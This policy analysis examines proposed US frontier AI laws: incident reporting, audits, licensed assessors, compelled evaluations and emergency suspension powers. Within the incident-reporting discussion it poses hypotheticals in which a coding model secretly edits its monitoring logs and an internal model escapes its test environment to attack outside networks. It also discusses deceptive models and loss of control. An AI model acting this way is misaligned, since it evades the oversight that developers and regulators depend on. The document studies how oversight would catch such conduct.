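Each large developer would also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had complied with its framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and the company would have to provide access to the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needed. A developer that followed a weak framework could still pass the audit. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds licensed assessors, who would judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

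Large developers would have to register once a year, disclose their main owners and pay a fee. Operating without a current registration would cost them $10,000 a day.

Other violations of section 4 would carry penalties of up to $1 million, and each day of a violation would count separately. A developer that filed a report 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million. Frontier developers in every tier could face these penalties. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and so could state attorneys general who opt in to receiving the reports.

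Suppose this law applied to the hypothetical developer, as a large developer, three weeks before its launch. The Commerce Department would already know who owned the company and whom to call. The latest quarterly summary might describe the model the engineers use every day, unless they had started using it after the company sent the summary. The summary would not have to mention a launch date, and the company could wait until release to publish its results.

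If the summary looked worrying, the Under Secretary would have few ways to follow up. Regulations could require more information in incident reports, but section 4 does not let the Under Secretary subpoena documents or question engineers. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can formally request information from the developers it supervises. US officials could try section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if it was still in force, or wait for the attorney general to sue and obtain documents through the lawsuit.

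### When an event becomes a reportable incident

The three state laws count four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The FRONTIER Act covers the same kinds of event but does not require death or injury for weight theft or loss of control.

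If a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights and no one was hurt, the state laws would not require the developer to report the theft as an incident. The danger comes later, when the spy's government runs the model without safeguards, and by then the developer may be unable to tell whether the stolen copy caused a particular death. The federal bill would require the developer to report the theft within 72 hours. Its wording would also cover a curious employee who opened a weights file without permission, so officials would probably receive some trivial reports.

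OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. SB 53 was in force, but no deaths or injuries were reported and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the hack to California unless its models had also deceived the company in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report would depend on whether the models were out of OpenAI's control. A model that attacks another company against its developer's wishes seems a clear example, but the bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer might argue that it could have shut the model down at any moment.

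Suppose engineers find that a coding model has secretly edited the logs they use to monitor it, to finish a task faster. All four texts cover deception that subverts a developer's monitoring, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for tests is sensible, since a company that had to report every time its own testers provoked deception might test less. The condition about risk is more troublesome, because the developer is the first to decide whether the edited logs point to a wider danger, and it has an obvious incentive to conclude that they don't.

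The cryptography findings of December 2026 would not count under any of these definitions, because the models did the work their developers wanted and remained under control. Officials would learn of such dangerous discoveries through risk assessments, if at all. The federal bill is somewhat better on this point, because its definition of catastrophic risk adds cyber weapons to the weapons listed in the state laws. A model that helps a human expert build a cyber weapon could therefore count as a catastrophic risk even if the model never attacks anything itself.

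Congress could have left these definitions to an agency, but that approach has delayed mandatory reporting of cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires organizations in important industries to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the duty does not begin until CISA issues a final rule defining which incidents and organizations are covered. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to more than 300,000 organizations, many of which thought it too broad. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

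The FRONTIER Act would probably avoid most of that delay because it defines incidents in the statute, applies to a small number of companies and gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a reporting system. But its vague terms may stay vague. The bill does not clearly authorize the Under Secretary to define "loss of control" by regulation, and since *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what the phrase means.

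### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A developer could argue that a framework forces it to publish opinions on a controversial subject, namely how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California support the objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children. xAI raised a similar argument in December 2025, when it sued over a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

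California's best reply comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a seller's services. Drug companies have to disclose side effects, and public companies financial risks. A commercial model's test results look much more like these disclosures than like a political opinion. The state laws also don't tell a developer what to conclude, so it can write that its model is safe as long as the statement is honest.

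The state could add that SB 53 mostly requires what the major developers already do. According to the legislature's findings, they already published frameworks voluntarily, though not always in enough detail. This makes the burden look small, but it does not settle the constitutional question, because a company that chooses to speak has not agreed that the state can require it to speak.

Under the First Amendment, the subject of a required report may matter more than its audience, although confidential reports seem easier to defend because no one has to address the public. In the *NetChoice* case, the assessments went to the state rather than to the public, and the court still found a First Amendment problem. Courts would probably uphold a duty to report that someone stole a model's weights, because that is a plain fact. A duty to explain what level of catastrophic risk is tolerable is more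 vulnerable. Without it, officials would have test results but no clear account of how the company interprets them.

Judges also suspected that California, in trying to regulate social media, wanted to influence which lawful speech the platforms allowed. The purpose of a law about biological weapons and stolen model weights is easier to separate from anyone's opinions, and preventing mass deaths is about as strong an interest as a government can claim. Both points would help the state even if a court applied a demanding test.

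### Whether federal law should replace state law

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress to pre-empt them, through an executive order that calls for Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so New York and Illinois could go ahead with theirs.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. The sponsors intend it to displace the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The ban on enforcement suggests that Congress would mean to include duties in existing laws, though a state might argue that those duties are not "new".

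States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, such as fraud statutes. They could also regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for their own purchases. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they govern how a company treats its employees. They would also become more important, because the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections.

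The Great American AI Act would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years. Section 9 covers fewer subjects but has no end date. The freeze would have restricted more laws at first, but states could have regulated again if Congress had done nothing useful by the time it ended.

The three state laws share a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer can currently satisfy most of them by writing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. The bill's sponsors want to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, and Levi and colleagues also see one emerging. The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law, because 50 legislatures could eventually adopt conflicting definitions or require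 incompatible tests.

Security is a stronger argument for a national rule. Reports about unreleased models and stolen weights are valuable to foreign spies, and each additional state office that stores them is another target. Federal agencies also have the intelligence and the weapons scientists needed to interpret these reports. An emergency office in Illinois is unlikely to know whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work, and it may not be able to get the classified information needed to find out.

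One argument against pre-emption is that the state laws already exist and California's portal is open, while the federal bill may not pass. States have also improved on one another's laws. New York shortened California's deadline, and Illinois added audits. The FRONTIER Act adopted both ideas and copied much of the wording on audits. Pre-emption would stop states from trying further improvements in these areas.

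Section 9's ban on state laws would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but the federal reporting system could take another 180 days to set up, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. For several months, a company might have no enforceable duty to report an incident to anyone. The bill also has no clause linking the ban to the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules under the First Amendment, it would have to decide whether Congress would have wanted the ban to survive without them.

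The ban on state incident reporting is also wider than the federal duty that would replace it. Section 9 refers to incidents involving any "AI model", but federal reports would cover only models above 10^26 operations. A state worried about a small model specialized in biology could not require the model's developer to report a theft of the weights, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover such a model.

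Congress could reduce duplication without banning state rules. All three state laws already let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also includes independent audits. If Congress enacted section 4 and delayed section 9 until the federal system was working, developers could eventually send most incident reports to one place, and the state laws would remain in force until then.

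## Authority to examine models, directly or through licensed assessors

A developer might state in its safety report that its model solved two of ten hacking problems. An official who reads the report can ask how hard the problems were and how long the model worked on them. An evaluator with access to the model can give it more time and better tools, and may find that it solves eight. In late 2026, no American law let officials test a model this way over a developer's objection. The Illinois audits that start in 2028 will mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework.

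### What each level of access reveals

"Access to a model" can mean anything from a customer account to a copy of the weights, so a statute has to specify what evaluators may demand.

| Level of access | What an evaluator can find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats customers, and how hard its safeguards are to get around | What the model can do without those safeguards |
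| Version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks | Whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test |
| Weights | The effects of further training, and internal activity that the model's answers do not show | What the developer trained the model on |
| Training records | Dangerous material in the data, leaked test questions, the behavior of earlier versions | How the company uses the model |
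| Staff | Known problems, tricks that improve performance, everyday internal use | Anything employees do not know or will not say |

Evaluators who have access to the weights can train the model further, as someone who stole them could, to test how easily its safeguards could be removed or a dangerous skill added. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights. Evaluators don't necessarily need their own copy, because the developer can let them train and inspect the model on the developer's own computers.

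Training records help evaluators judge how far to trust a test result. If the test questions were in the training data, for example, the model may have memorized the answers. If a model has no customers, staff interviews and logs of internal use may be the only evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give officials very deep access to AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill that September. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights, the software that runs the system, and details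 of its training and design.

The bill would bar a developer that did not comply from deploying its system. It defines deployment as giving anyone access outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the system for download. Violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The minimum might not deter a large company, since one with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day.

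The program would offer standardized and classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The department would also arrange independent outside assessments where feasible. The program would look for signs that a system could escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help a foreign adversary build weapons. The bill also lists a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets among the risks, though a laboratory test before release could hardly measure that.

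The department would give each developer a formal report on its system's risks, and within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Despite the bar on release, a system would not have to pass any test. A developer that had handed over everything could receive an alarming report and release its system the next day. The bill is less clear about unfinished tests. It requires developers to "participate in the program" but does not define participation or give the department a deadline. If participation includes waiting for the results, a slow department could delay a release for months. Otherwise, a developer could launch as soon as it had delivered the files.

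*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, praises the bill but criticizes it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before they start training a system or using it internally. The bill would not make disclosure automatic at that stage, but a company would count as a developer once it took steps to begin a training run, and the department could request materials at any time. Officials who already knew about an internal model could probably demand it, as long as the company had built it "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

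In September 2026, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

### A government test that cannot block release

OpenAI has proposed a compulsory test that would interfere much less with releases. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Fatima Faisal Khan examines each provision of the company's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law.

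Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for instance because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

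OpenAI has an interest in a test that cannot stop its products, but the design has advantages. It would keep any single office from deciding which models the public may use, a prospect Khan considers a legitimate concern. A mistaken finding would do less damage because the developer could publish a rebuttal and launch anyway. The public would also learn what CAISI found, which it did not learn in late 2026.

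Khan argues that an evaluation is really a gate only if the evaluator can withhold permission. She compares an evaluation without that power to a well-funded government red team combined with a duty to disclose. She thinks publicity before a release and liability afterwards could work for most risks, but neither would undo a biological attack.

The deadline weakens the requirement most when CAISI is busiest, because developers automatically get permission to release their models if CAISI hasn't finished testing in time. If three developers submitted models in the same two weeks, CAISI might finish testing only one before all three could be released. Khan suggests replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension, so that developers wouldn't benefit from CAISI's delays. Congress would also need to start the review period only when evaluators had full access, or a developer could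 use up the time by delaying access. CAISI would need enough staff and money to meet any deadline.

The blueprint would have CAISI develop some of its methods with the developers, who have much of the expertise. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their help but warns that a government agency could end up lending its authority to standards that industry wrote. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over them.

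### Private assessors with a government license

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require each developer in the bill's top tier to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an applicant for a license would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, its staff's qualifications, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

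The bill defines that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor might therefore have to decide how much medical progress would justify a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. Two competent assessors could reach different answers, and voters might reasonably object to a private company deciding it.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's license if its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence. An assessor would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rule would give assessors a strong reason to report problems, though it might also lead them to report many trivial ones.

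Developers would have to give assessors timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and other information that the assessors reasonably needed. "Systems" should cover the model itself, probably including a version without safeguards, but the bill does not mention access to weights. Developers could impose security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Assessors would have to describe any serious limit on their work. Refusing access would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the US attorney general could ask a court to order compliance.

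Assessors would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and would cover internal use as well as released models. Each report would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Several deadlines would follow:

- Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the assessor how it has responded or will respond to the recommendations.
- Within 7 days of that answer, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
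- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the assessor's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If an assessor discovered that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer's response and the assessor's opinion would then have to reach the Under Secretary within 21 days.

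The bill would penalize a developer for failing to respond to the recommendations but does not clearly require it to follow them. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could make following the recommendations mandatory in some cases.

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or investigate a critical safety incident. But the July bill does not give government staff any power to test a model themselves. Officials could demand the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials, which might include test logs, and CAISI could still test by agreement. If officials doubted an assessor's work, however, they would have to ask that assessor or another to repeat it. Congress could fix this by extending the assessors' right of access to the Under Secretary's staff.

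Licensed assessors would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion could not sue, however careless the assessor had been. Some protection is probably necessary, because one disaster could bankrupt a small assessor and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But this immunity is very broad, and it leaves the threat of losing their licenses as assessors' main reason to be careful. A cap on damages would have protected them while still giving them some financial reason to be careful.

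### Audits before release and examiners on site

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants developers to release a covered model only after an independent audit confirms that it meets standards written by NIST (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). This is stricter than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which requires developers to take part in testing but does not require their models to pass.

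Cantwell also wants continuous testing by government and outside experts. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that tests of whether a model can design biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be well placed to find out whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell published no legislative text in October, and the aide said she had not yet decided how to enforce the standards. Earlier in the year, she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards.

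*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes embedding federal examiners in the companies that develop the most advanced models, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development, so they could notice a dangerous internal model long before any launch. The main drawback is that examiners who spend years alongside a company's staff may come to share its outlook. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent this by limiting how long its inspectors stay at one plant.

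Congress had more options by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. The first, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would not pre-empt stronger state laws, unlike the July version. The second is a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members. The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a release.

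Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The companies that signed the September accord had already promised to do so. Without a licensing law, a developer can choose an auditor with weak methods.

### Speed, independence and secrecy

For a single release, an assessor or examiner already working inside the company would probably be fastest, because they would have access and know its systems. Government testers may have to arrange access for each new model. But a government program could start sooner, since the Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows 90 days to set one up. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first assessor with room for a client was licensed.

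The government often uses private assessors when it has too many assessments to carry out itself. Khan cites FedRAMP, a federal program that vets cloud services. She thinks that with about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than private assessment. She allows that the workload may grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, and that a mix of government and private testing would then be reasonable.

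Assessors have a conflict of interest if the companies they assess choose and pay them. In such a small market, losing one client could cost an assessor a large part of its income. The FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on the results of the annual compliance audit, but it leaves the conflict rules for licensed assessors to later regulations. Khan recommends rotating auditors or having someone else select them. The Under Secretary could also assign assessors and charge developers for the work.

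Government evaluators do not depend on developers for income, but they have conflicts of interest too. Agencies want to use the best models and may hesitate to antagonize the companies that supply them. A president could also press an agency to be lenient with a favored company, or harsh with one that had criticized the administration. Publishing methods and results would make such bias harder to hide.

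The Hawley-Blumenthal bill concentrates the secrecy risk most, since the Energy Department might hold several companies' model weights in one place. The department has guarded nuclear weapons data for decades, but the collection would be a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Private assessors might not need copies of the weights, but each would give more people access to trade secrets. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could also choose to receive assessment reports. Assessors would need security clearances for tests that draw on classified weapons knowledge.

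The division of work that Cantwell's aide suggested therefore makes sense. Government scientists could test for weapons risks, and licensed assessors could monitor how a company uses and protects its models throughout the year.

### When a search needs a judge

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. If a company refuses entry, an inspector normally needs a warrant. To get one, the agency must show a judge that it is following reasonable standards for deciding whom to inspect, but it does not have to suspect a crime.

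The Supreme Court allowed an exception to the warrant requirement in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court upheld the inspection because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect less privacy. For such inspections to be lawful, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry and must need to inspect without warrants to do so. The law must also tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion.

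*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow this exception is. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to the police on demand and made refusal a crime. The Court struck the requirement down because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. It noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards.

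Frontier AI might become the fifth industry that the Supreme Court considers closely regulated, and so open to inspection without a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court said that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public. The developer of a model that can break into hospital networks would struggle to argue the same. In a 1981 case about mines, the Court said that a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could qualify without a long history of regulation. But Congress has barely regulated frontier AI so far, and an agency that relied on the exception could lose its power to inspect in its first lawsuit.

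A statute can avoid this risk by giving developers a quick hearing. The agency would choose models by published criteria, such as training above a threshold, and send the developer a written demand naming the model, the tests and the access it needed. The developer would have a few days to object to a judge, with no fines until the judge ruled. If officials feared that the developer would destroy evidence, they could seek a warrant without telling it first. With short deadlines, the process might take about a week.

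The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such procedure, and its fines could start accumulating as soon as a developer refused. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. Using private assessors may not avoid the Fourth Amendment, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

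### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the case that recognized trade secrets as property, Monsanto objected that the Environmental Protection Agency could use its pesticide test data to evaluate competitors' products and could disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court's decision depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing them in violation of that guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted later, because Monsanto knew how the agency might use it and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides.

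Congress could follow this approach by making access for evaluators a condition of releasing a frontier model and setting out in advance how evaluators may use what they learn. A developer might cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that selling an ordinary product, in that case raisins, is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous, so Congress would strengthen the law by putting evidence of frontier models' dangers on the record when passing it.

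Disclosure to the public or to competitors is harder to defend than a confidential examination. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish cigarette makers' secret ingredient lists. But in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court said that the government can generally make reasonable health and safety inspections a condition of a permit.

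The safest statute would limit evaluators to testing and forbid them to share a developer's material with competitors or use it to build the government's own models. It would require them to work on the developer's computers where possible and delete any copies afterwards. It could also guarantee compensation for leaks. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes none of these limits, though general trade secret law would still apply. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act provides more protection by allowing redactions and security rules and exempting assessments from public records requests.

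### Three ways to test the reluctant developer

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the hypothetical developer could not lawfully launch its model in three weeks if it refused the Energy Department's requests. It might pay the fines, but most companies would probably hand over the weights. The department could then test the model without its safeguards and might also demand details of how the engineers already use it. The developer could still launch on schedule even if the department found that the model could break into well-defended networks.

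OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before the launch. If Congress had set a 15-day deadline, starting when CAISI received full access, the developer would have to provide that access within the first six days to keep its launch date. If CAISI finished in time, the developer would have to publish the findings, which would give hospitals and utilities some warning, though attackers would read them too. If CAISI was busy with another company's model, the developer could launch without a completed test. The evaluation would not restrict the engineers' internal use, for which the blueprint proposes separate, periodic assessments.

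Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would depend on the developer's size. A middle-tier company would need only a compliance auditor, and officials could not order an assessment of its model. A top-tier company would already have an assessor with access to its staff and systems, who might have known about the model for months.

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment as soon as officials heard about the launch, but the bill sets no deadline for completing one. Even if the assessor delivered its report that same day, the developer would have 14 days to respond and the assessor another 7 to judge the response, so the assessor might not issue its opinion until launch day. If it concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

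## Authority to stop a model's development or release

In late 2026, the United States had no statute designed to let officials halt a frontier model because of what it could do. When the Commerce Department cut off access to two of Anthropic's models that June, it used export law, which left American staff free to keep training and using them. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the department an emergency power to halt models on the basis of their capabilities.

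### Permission, emergency orders and punishment

"Blocking a model" can mean refusing permission before release, ordering a halt in an emergency, or punishing a company that has broken a rule, and each requires different evidence.

Under a permission system, such as the one Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create, a developer may not release a model until an official approves it. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough. If its evidence is weak, officials can keep the model off the market without having to prove anything. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's bar on release is milder because it applies only to developers that refuse to take part in testing.

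Under an emergency power, a developer may release its model unless an official intervenes. The official has to justify intervening with a prediction that serious harm is close. The evidence for that prediction will usually be incomplete, because an official who waited for proof would act too late.

To punish a company, the government has to prove that the company broke a particular rule, beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case and as more likely than not in most civil ones. The government does not have to predict anything, and it often does not have to show that anyone was hurt. But a fine does not by itself take a model out of use.

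American drug law contains all three powers. A manufacturer must provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works before selling it. The health secretary can suspend an approved drug immediately if it is an "imminent hazard" to public health. The government has apparently used this power only once, against a diabetes drug in 1977. Prosecutors can charge a company that sells an unapproved drug.

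Suppose evaluators find that a model gives a novice useful advice about a pathogen in 3 of 20 attempts, and biologists disagree about whether the advice would work in a laboratory. That doubt would probably keep the model off the market under a permission system, but it would favor the developer under an emergency power. Prosecutors would have no case unless the developer had, for example, lied about the result.

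### What the Commerce Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the July 2026 U.S. House of Representatives text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk and set out the facts and reasons in writing. The power would cover frontier developers of every size.

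If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the finding would have to include a technical assessment using them. That requirement would give the Secretary a reason not to publish methods. The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, the department's specialist, but could act without the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts only certain users or uses, or that prohibits a model's release only until the developer adds a specified safeguard. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger.

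The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by helping with a weapon (in this bill, including a cyber weapon), by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The requirement that the risk be imminent is weaker than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a model that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years, because the risk exists today even if the harm would come later. A court might still give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", so an order would be more likely to survive if the Secretary showed that the harm could come soon.

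### Slow harms and internal models

The phrase "single incident" excludes many slow harms. Suppose a model helps thousands of fraudsters write convincing messages, and over a year they steal $3 billion from 200,000 people. The Secretary could not issue an order, even though the total is three times the threshold, because the average theft is $15,000 and people are directing the frauds.

Some slow harms have a single origin. For example, a pathogen that a model helped to design might spread for months before it killed more than 50 people, but all the deaths would result from one release of the pathogen.

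Code-breaking falls between these cases. If a model helped criminals build a tool that broke a common form of encryption, the criminals might empty thousands of accounts over a year. The developer would argue that each theft was a separate incident. Officials would answer that the model's help with a cyber weapon was the incident and that all the losses arose from it. The bill's wording slightly favors the officials, but Congress could easily clarify it.

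A model used only inside a company fits the definition well, because the bill covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. If an internal model repeatedly escaped its test environment and attacked outside networks, the Secretary could order the company to stop using or training it. No other federal power described so far clearly allows such an order.

The definition works less well if the internal model is dangerous because it speeds up AI research. The model itself may never attack anything, but officials would worry about what its successors could do. They would struggle to identify a single future incident to which the current model would materially contribute.

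The Secretary would also have to learn about the internal model. Only the licensed assessors of the largest developers would have a duty to refer imminent risks. For smaller developers, officials would depend mainly on incident reports and whistleblowers.

### Forty-five days, then ninety

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a "preliminary determination" that an imminent catastrophic risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was served. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary could serve the order immediately and explain in writing why there was no time for notice.

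Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the developer asks for a hearing on the last day allowed.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | The order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | March 4 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | March 11 | Last day to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | April 10 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
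| 45 | April 15 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | July 13 | A final order issued on April 14 lapses unless renewed |

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the hearing's outcome. In this example, the decision is due on a Saturday and the provisional order lapses the following Thursday. That leaves the Secretary three working days to complete a final order with a written finding strong enough to be upheld in court.

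An earlier request for a hearing would not help the Secretary much, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 1, the decision would be due by day 31 and the order would lapse by day 38 at the latest. The Secretary would have about five weeks only if the developer never asked for a hearing.

The Secretary controls both decisions, and staff can draft the final order during the hearing, which makes the deadline easier to meet. It becomes a serious problem if the hearing produces new evidence that officials need to check. If the decision came on day 46, the Secretary could not issue a final order. A second provisional order would need materially different facts, so a one-day delay could end the restrictions on a model that the Secretary still considered dangerous. Congress could keep the provisional order in force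 until a week after the decision, even if the decision came late, with an outer limit of perhaps 60 days to prevent stalling.

The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the imminent risk had passed. A developer that thought it had solved the problem could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

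### Modified copies and new models

A developer could otherwise evade a suspension order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. Section 8 therefore extends an order to any model made by modifying the original's weights, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. It also covers any model developed after the order arrives if the developer trained it "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings. Both rules apply unless the order provides otherwise.

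The rule on new models closes an obvious loophole, but it may be too broad. Developers often train small, cheap models on the outputs of large ones, and most of these small models would be harmless. The Secretary could exempt them in the order, but only if the department knew about them.

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them break it. An unrelated company that had already downloaded the model's weights could keep running it, so the power is useful only before the weights are published.

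### Courts and penalties

A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court on ordinary legal grounds until the Secretary issued a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would decide whether it had been justified. The Secretary would not have to publish the provisional order, although congressional committees would receive a copy. The bill lets courts hear claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether this includes a claim that a particular order is unconstitutional.

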